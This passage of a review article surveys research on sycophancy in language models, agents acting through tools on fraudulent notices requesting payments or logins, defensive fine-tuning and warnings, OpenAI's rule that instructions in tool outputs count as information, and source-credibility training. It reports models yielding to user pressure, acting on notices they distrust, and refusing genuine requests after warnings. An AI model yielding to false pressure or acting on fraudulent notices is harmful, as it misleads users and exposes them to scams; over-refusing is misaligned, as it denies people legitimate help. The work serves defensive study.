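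*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, a 2025 paper that introduces a method called SMART, tested whether models trained against sycophancy still accept correct suggestions. In the test, a user suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. After supervised training against sycophancy, the models accepted the right answer 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. With SMART, which rewards models during reasoning, they accepted it 64.8% to 79.6% of the time. Some reluctance was reasonable because the user added "I am not sure".

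*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguished pressure from evidence more clearly. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" In the other, the model received a reference note, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, that supported the right answer. The researchers used DPO to train four small models to resist pressure, and tested each on four sets of questions.

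The training made models yield less to pressure in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, it also made the model worse at using evidence in at least one of the two forms tested. On a fact-checking set, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes after reading a note 53.7 points less often. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3 8B, which had been the hardest model to pressure before the training and became easier to pressure after it.

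Training on both goals together worked better. On the same fact-checking set, Llama still yielded 26.4 points less often and used the notes slightly better than before. But in seven of the 16 combinations, the two abilities didn't improve together. Ma and colleagues found that yielding and updating rely on many of the same parts of a model, which may explain why it's hard to change one without the other.

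They also presented each note as the user's own claim, beginning with "I think". Before any training, this lowered each of the four models' average correction rate by about 7 to 15 points, although the evidence was the same.

### Room to reconsider

Some of the conflict between resisting persuasion and accepting correction may come from making models answer too quickly. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write either a short or a long reply, measured in tokens (words and pieces of words), before giving a final answer.

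| Qwen3 4B, general-knowledge questions | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| At most 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The loss with short replies was small enough to be chance. The gain with long replies was statistically significant, although the user had given no argument at all. Being asked to reconsider can therefore help a model, and whether it does depends on how accurate the model was to begin with:

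change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Here a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers corrected, and k is the share of right answers dropped. With long replies, 66% of Qwen's first answers were right, so accuracy rises by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, or 5.7 points. If a model corrected and dropped answers at the same rates but started above 76% accuracy, the challenge would lower its accuracy.

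Lee also altered Qwen's internal activity to stop it from dropping right answers. When the model had to answer without reasoning, it dropped none, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Stengel-Eskin's team limited most replies to 80 tokens, so short replies might explain part of the overcorrection in their experiment. But Lee didn't train any models and used none with more than 8 billion parameters, so nobody has yet tested this explanation on resist-only training.

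### Acting on notices the model distrusts

These experiments all measure answers, but an AI assistant with tools can also act on a false claim, for example by making a payment. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that distrusts a message will refuse to act on it. They wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine one from the same fictional organization. Of the false notices, 79 were requests for payments or login details, and 117 concerned practical matters such as a changed schedule or location.

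A model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for submitting forms, making payments, sending messages and adding calendar events. The researchers repeated the test without the rating step, and again with a warning that urgent notices about deadlines, accounts and payments are often fraudulent. The second column of figures in this table comes from the test without ratings, and all the other columns come from tests with them.

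| Model | Harmful actions | Harmful actions, no rating step | Harmful actions on notices rated 3 or lower | Harmful actions after a warning | Genuine requests carried out | Genuine requests carried out after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 98% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 91% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
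| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 97% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 48% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. Asking for a rating still reduced harmful actions by an average of 15 points, so a test that always asks for one can make a model look safer than it would be in ordinary use.

The kind of notice mattered too. Gemini refused every false request for a payment or login details, but acted on 48% of the false practical notices, even though it gave those an average rating of just 1.70. A model often can't check whether an office has really moved, and the user had asked it to act. The scoring also didn't distinguish between acting silently and acting while warning the user.

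Much of the harmful action came from models following the user's request. When the user only forwarded a notice and asked the assistant to use its judgment, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Among distrusted notices, the rate of harmful actions fell from 67% to 27%. But genuine actions also fell by a similar proportion.

The results were similar when the researchers adapted real attacks, using 104 false claims from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages. The four open models acted on 65% to 99% of the claims and messages they rated 3 or lower.

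### Distrust, discrimination and action

The warning cut Gemini's rate of harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of genuine requests Gemini carried out from 89% to 48%. Part of the drop in genuine requests carried out may come from the warning's wording, which told models to verify such claims through an independent official channel before acting. None of the four tools could do that, so a model that followed the warning strictly would have had to refuse genuine requests too.

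The results distinguish three model behaviors that people might expect to occur together: stating distrust of false notices, rating genuine notices higher than false ones (discrimination), and acting more safely by refusing harmful requests while still carrying out genuine ones.

In one experiment, making attacks less credible to models only slightly reduced harmful actions. Kanaan and colleagues added obvious signs of a scam, such as spelling mistakes and urgent capitals, to 395 attacks without changing the requests they contained. The average credibility rating fell by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

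Distrust can also rise while discrimination gets worse. In a separate test, Gemma 2 27B rated genuine information and stories that other models had written to be misleading. After the researchers showed it an unrelated message, its ratings fell by 0.19 for the stories and 0.30 for the genuine information, so the gap between them shrank. (The stories were a poor test of spotting falsehoods, because a check of 150 found that most were true and none were verifiably false.)

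Making a model better at telling false notices from genuine ones doesn't guarantee that it will act more safely either. The warning improved this ability in all five models, but one of them, Qwen3 14B, still acted on 97% of the false notices. Adding examples of false notices and explaining what was wrong with them prevented no more harmful actions than the plain warning did. Reminding the models of their own ratings helped, but on average no more than the warning did.

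### Fine-tuning on false notices

Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 249 false notices, where the right response was to take no action, and 249 genuine ones, where it was to do what the user asked. A control version of each model had the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. They trained each version three times and tested it on the 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests.

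| Model and test | Harmful actions: untrained | Harmful actions: control | Harmful actions: trained on both | Genuine requests carried out: untrained | Genuine requests carried out: trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with rating step | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama, without | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, with rating step | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
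| Gemma, without | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

With the rating step, the training prevented most harmful actions. It barely reduced how often Llama carried out genuine requests, but Gemma's rate fell by more than 13 points. Without the rating step, the protection was much weaker, and Llama's result varied so much between runs that the researchers couldn't rule out that the training had no effect compared with the control. The training data contained no rating questions, so the models hadn't simply learned to refuse after giving a low rating.

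The control models became more willing to act on attacks than the untrained ones. Training an assistant to carry out genuine requests can therefore make it less safe if that training never includes a request it should refuse. The benefit of training against persuasion also looks larger when measured against the control. With the rating step, it cut Llama's harmful actions by 69.9 points compared with the control and 50.2 points compared with the untrained model.

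Combining the training with a message that explained examples of false notices reduced harmful actions further, to 12.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Gemma. But the models then carried out only 76.0% and 71.6% of genuine requests, and the researchers advise against the combination. The researchers used the same four tools in training and testing, so the results don't show whether the protection would extend to other tools, such as a web browser.

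### OpenAI's rules for retrieved text

Developers also write rules for how their models should treat outside text. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Spec's central framework is a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction a level of authority, which determines which one the model should follow when instructions conflict.

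Text from web pages ranks low in the order of authority set by OpenAI's Model Spec. Under a rule in the first version, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the model should assume by default that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and any instructions in them "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes a similar order in the second version, with untrusted data at the bottom and ignored by default.

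This rule covers which commands a model should obey and doesn't help it decide which claims to believe. A statement on a page that a vacuum cleaner runs for 60 minutes contains no command to ignore, but the model still has to judge whether the figure is right.

OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 states aims such as "maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users". OpenAI says it has begun gathering difficult prompts that test each principle, to measure whether models meet these aims. A useful test for claims in retrieved pages would count how often a model accepts false claims and rejects true ones. The action tests by Kanaan and colleagues can't provide that measure for ChatGPT, because none of the five models tested came from OpenAI.

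## What resistance training does to the choice of sources

Training a model to resist persuasion could also change which pages it cites. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same questions and search results before and after the training and counting its links each time. No known published study has done this, although one may exist. Researchers who train models this way usually look at the answers instead. For example, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions where persuasion had worked, then measured how firmly the models held to their correct answers.

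The nearest evidence comes from Schuster and colleagues, who trained a model to ignore repeated claims and measured which source's answer it preferred.

### Training a model to ignore copies

In their earlier tests, a claim that appeared twice could outweigh a government source. Schuster and colleagues tried to correct this in Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models they had tested. They used two copies of it. The teacher kept its original weights, while the student had 16 million trainable LoRA weights added to it. Training repeated these steps:

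1. The teacher reads two conflicting tables, each shown once, and gives each answer a probability.
2. The student reads the same two tables, each shown once.
3. The student reads them again, but with one table, chosen at random, shown twice.
4. The training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities in both cases closer to the teacher's.

The quantity to reduce is

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher ‖ student with repetition)

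D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives an answer probability p and the student gives it q, then

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

As a made-up example, suppose the teacher gives a registry's answer a probability of 0.80. Before training, the student also gives it 0.80 when each table appears once, but only 0.50 when the rival table appears twice. The two divergences are 0 and 0.193, and the second has a weight of 0.8, so the loss is 0.8 × 0.193 = 0.154. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.78 without repetition and 0.70 with it, the loss falls to 0.021. The student then favors the registry slightly less when nothing is repeated, but repeating the rival table lowers the probability by only 0.08 instead of 0.30.

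A final 200 steps used only the term without repetition, to bring back more of the original preferences. (An appendix gives the first weight as 200 instead of 0.2. This must be a misprint, because it would make the second weight negative.)

The training data had 1,500 conflicts about 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. The researchers then tested the model on 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as the sources, to see whether the training carried over to new kinds of source. These are averages over seven training runs, in percentage points:

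| Conflict | Preference for government, before | After | Shift caused by repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Subtracting the shift from the preference shows which side the model favours when the rival claim appears twice. Before training, it favoured the repeated unsourced claim over the government's answer by about 16 points, and after training it favoured the government's answer by about 12. When the repeated claim came from social media users, the model favoured that claim by about 30 points before training and the government's answer by about 2 afterwards.

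The results after training also reflect a prompt that told the model to work out which sources supported each answer and assess their credibility. Schuster and colleagues don't report results for the training without this prompt, and prompts alone can have large effects. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to maintain correct answers, its robustness on medical questions rose by 56.3 points. The credibility prompt alone didn't restore the original source order in the Gemma models, so the training must have helped, but we can't tell how much. The prompt may also explain why the preference for government over social media rose, since the training was meant to keep that preference unchanged.

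The training may also have a drawback. Afterwards, the model treated two users who each had a table more like two users named above a single table, which is a mistake if the second user checked the fact separately. Every extra table in the training examples was a copy that the model was supposed to ignore, so it never practised accepting a second report that added evidence. This resembles the training that taught other models only to resist persuasion and made them reject good corrections.

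This was also a forced choice between two answers, and the model wrote no links. Answers and links can change separately. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), researchers amplified the internal components that make a model cite, and recovered more than 90% of its missing citations with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. Weakening such components removed nine of 13 wrong citations, with a small loss of accuracy. A model trained to prefer the registry's answer might therefore still link to the social media post.

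### Deference to users and to sources

Most training against persuasion targets pressure from the user, and it may do little to change how much a model trusts sources. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models on trivia questions with a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that were correct without it.

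They then looked for the cause inside open models. A model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. Kumar and Chopra averaged the change in these numbers when a source endorsed a wrong answer, and called the result the source direction. They did the same for a user who claimed to be an expert. They could then remove either direction from the model's activations:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

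Here h is a list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The table shows how much less often three models went along with wrong answers, in percentage points:

| Model | User direction removed: wrong answers from users | User direction removed: wrong answers from sources | Source direction removed: wrong answers from sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.6 | 10.8 | 69.6 |
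| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.1 | 9.4 | 77.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 33.8 | 0.0 | 64.3 |

Making these models less deferential to users barely reduced their deference to sources. In OLMo, however, removing the source direction reduced deference to users by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did.

Kumar and Chopra edited models as they ran rather than training them, and didn't test whether the edited models still used correct information from sources. Training could have wider effects than these edits, and there is some evidence that it does. Ma and colleagues found that training small models to resist user pressure often made them worse at using reference notes.

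A model's ranking of sources seems to form early. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families, from before post-training to release. The earliest versions already ranked sources in the same order as the finished ones. By contrast, the tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Ordinary post-training therefore seems not to change the ranking, though training designed to change it might.

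### Training on credibility labels

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to change how much weight a model gives each document. They labelled the documents in about 15,000 training examples as high, medium or low in credibility, and had GPT-3.5 write explanations that used the labels to reach the known right answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations.

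The training labels reflected only how well a document matched the question, and not who had published it. For the tests, the researchers also took account of dates and sources, with each score running from 1 to 3:

credibility = min(relevance after a deduction for age, source reliability)

A highly relevant but somewhat old page from a reliable source might score min(2, 3) = 2. A page from an unreliable source scores 1 no matter how relevant or recent it is.

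These are the shares of questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly in two tests. In one, 80% of the documents were outdated or irrelevant, and in the other, 75% were fake news articles:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Outdated or irrelevant documents | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, no labels | 43.3% | 17.9% |
| No extra training, with labels | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary question-answering training, with labels | 58.9% | 38.3% |
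| Credibility training, with labels | 82.6% | 44.2% |

Labels in the prompt helped only a little until the model had learned to use them. But on fake news, ordinary training accounts for 17 points of the improvement, and credibility training adds only about 6. Some of those 6 points may come from practice in writing explanations, which the ordinary training didn't include.

The fake news test was also easier than the web. The researchers had the articles generated for the test, so they knew which were fake and labelled their sources as unreliable. The test shows that a model can learn to follow good labels, but not that anyone can supply them on the web. It also scored answers, not citations.

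To avoid manual labels, *CrEst* (2025) estimates each document's credibility from how closely it agrees with the others. This could work well when the documents are independent. But copies agree perfectly, so a network that posts one claim on hundreds of sites might get high scores unless the system detects the copying first.

### A citation for each side

A model can also leave the choice to the reader by giving every conflicting answer with its source. In *Adaptive Question Answering*, Shaier, Kobren and Ogren (2024) built datasets for this task. They scored whether a model gave at least one, two or three of the expected answers, and whether it named the right document for each. A model that gave two right answers but attributed one to the wrong document would score 50% for citation accuracy.

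Without examples or extra training, the five models tested gave no citations on ambiguous questions, and the best gave both answers only 4.3% of the time. Asked who played Warden Hodges in the British sitcom *Dad's Army*, a model without examples answered only "Bill Pertwee". With worked examples in the prompt, a model also gave Martin Savage and cited a document for each answer.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA increased by 33.3 percentage points the share of questions for which it gave both answers. When questions required several documents and irrelevant ones were mixed in, the best fine-tuned models still gave two of the expected answers only 17.3% of the time and three only 8.6% of the time. Their citation accuracy was also poor. These models date from 2023, and current search products cite sources without such training.

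Of everything covered here, this training would change links most directly, because a single page that disagrees with the official one would get a link alongside it. False pages would also get links. In some of the datasets, the researchers created the conflict by replacing the right name in a document with another, and a model had to report both names to get full marks. Unless readers had some guidance on which page is more likely to be right, a fabricated claim would look as well supported as a true one.

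### Filters and rerankers

Search companies can also act before the model reads anything, by looking for pages that someone has edited to win citations. They have three main options:

| Method | What happens to a suspect page | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The model never sees it | A mistake removes useful evidence |
| Reranker | It moves down the results and may drop out | The ranking model can itself be fooled |
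| Label | The model sees it with a warning | The model has to learn to use the warning |

In an invented example, a search finds 1,000 pages, 100 of them manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of the manipulative pages but wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 of each. Removing the flagged pages would therefore lose one honest page for every manipulative one. Labeling them would do less damage, because the model could still use a flagged page that had good evidence.

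Pan and colleagues report that their label-trained model did better than models that discarded documents with low credibility. They argue that discarding loses useful information when the labels are imprecise. But the models that discarded documents hadn't had the same training, which may explain some of the difference.

Researchers can train rerankers on manipulated text, a method called adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that stronger adversarial training made ranking models more resistant to swapped words, often without making them worse at ordinary ranking. But the standard methods didn't reliably help against queries or sentences inserted into a page, and in rerankers, stronger training was sometimes associated with less resistance to these insertions. Inserting queries is similar to keyword stuffing, so a reranker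 with this training could still be vulnerable to keyword stuffing.

Newer work deals specifically with optimized pages. Wen and colleagues list GEO-Flag, which detects such pages, and Counter-GEO-Bench, which tests defences against edits that distort information.

Any such system needs a definition of manipulation. A page owner who adds a clear answer to a common question has both optimized and improved the page. Martinez argues that the definition should depend on whether an edit is truthful, preserves the meaning, is open about its purpose and contains no hidden instructions. A detector based only on style can't check most of these criteria.

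### Three predictions

The evidence is consistent with at least three predictions about how resistance training would affect citations. The model might link to more institutional sources, because it gives less weight to repeated claims from other sources. It might link to fewer pages of every kind, because it gives less weight to sources in general. Or its links might hardly change, because the search system already largely determines which pages it cites.

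A made-up example shows how to tell these apart. Suppose each search returns two institutional pages and eight others, and before training the model links to 50% of the institutional pages and 25% of the others.

| Outcome | Institutional pages linked | Other pages linked | Links per answer | Institutional share of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 25% | 3.0 | 33% |
| More institutional sources | 70% | 20% | 3.0 | 47% |
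| Fewer citations overall | 40% | 20% | 2.4 | 33% |
| Little change | 50% | 25% | 3.0 | 33% |

A model could give fewer links overall and also shift towards institutions, so detecting both changes requires measuring the number of links and the institutional share.

Researchers could test whether the search results determine which sources a model cites by giving both the original and the trained model two different sets of results for each question. They would have to repeat each run several times. If changing the results altered the cited links far more than changing the model did, that would support the third prediction.

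The experiment with repeated tables supports the first prediction, but only for conflicts in which someone repeats a claim that contradicts an institution's. The training is designed not to change the model's preferences when nothing is repeated. Because it repeated either table at random, the model should also learn to discount an institution's repeated claims.

Support for the second prediction is indirect. Some resist-only models refused to answer, and some models trained to resist pressure used reference notes less. A model that relied less on what it read might answer from memory and link to fewer sources. But it might still link to a page it distrusts, just as models acted on false notices despite low credibility ratings.

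The third prediction draws on the finding that ChatGPT's retrieval counts explained far more of the variation in citations between pages than the pages' own properties did. That finding comes from comparing pages under the same model, so it doesn't show how much a different model would matter. ChatGPT also links to only a few of the pages it consults, so the model's preferences could still strongly affect which ones it cites.

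The effect probably depends on what the training targets. Training against user pressure seems likely to change little, because the user direction had little effect on trust in sources. Training on repetition or credibility labels is more likely to move links towards institutions.

### The costs of distrust

More links to institutions would often be an improvement, but they aren't always right. Suppose again that a registry is right 90% of the time and a forum user 60%, and that they disagree about a question with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the chance that the user is right is

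(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.14

A model that always sided with the registry would therefore be wrong in one disagreement in seven, each time rejecting somebody who was right.

Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but don't propose that models learn a fixed ranking of sources. They point out that industries can capture or lobby institutions, and that institutions tend to reproduce inequalities of race and gender. On such matters, individuals from marginalized groups can be more credible than the official account.

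Resistance training could help or hurt small publishers, depending on whether a model learns to distrust copied claims or unfamiliar names. Suppose 30 shops copy a manufacturer's claim that a vacuum cleaner runs for 60 minutes, and one small website tests it and measures 40. A model that ignored copies would count the shops as a single source, so it would be more likely to cite the small website. If it ranked sources by fame instead, it would probably cite the manufacturer.

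Credibility labels could especially hurt small publishers. In the formula that Pan and colleagues used, a low source rating caps a page's score, so even an excellent test on a poorly rated website stays at the bottom. Small, unrated websites could fare just as badly. Martinez notes that these choices distribute attention, authority and revenue. In the made-up example of a shift towards institutions, links to the other pages fall by a fifth, from 2.0 to 1.6 per answer, although the pages themselves are unchanged.

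Developers could reduce these drawbacks by including training cases in which an individual has better evidence than an institution. For example, a water company's page might say that a town's tap water is safe, while a resident posts a laboratory report that shows high levels of lead. The model should link to both pages and explain what the report found. If the resident had only repeated a rumour, the model should give the post little weight, however many people had shared it.
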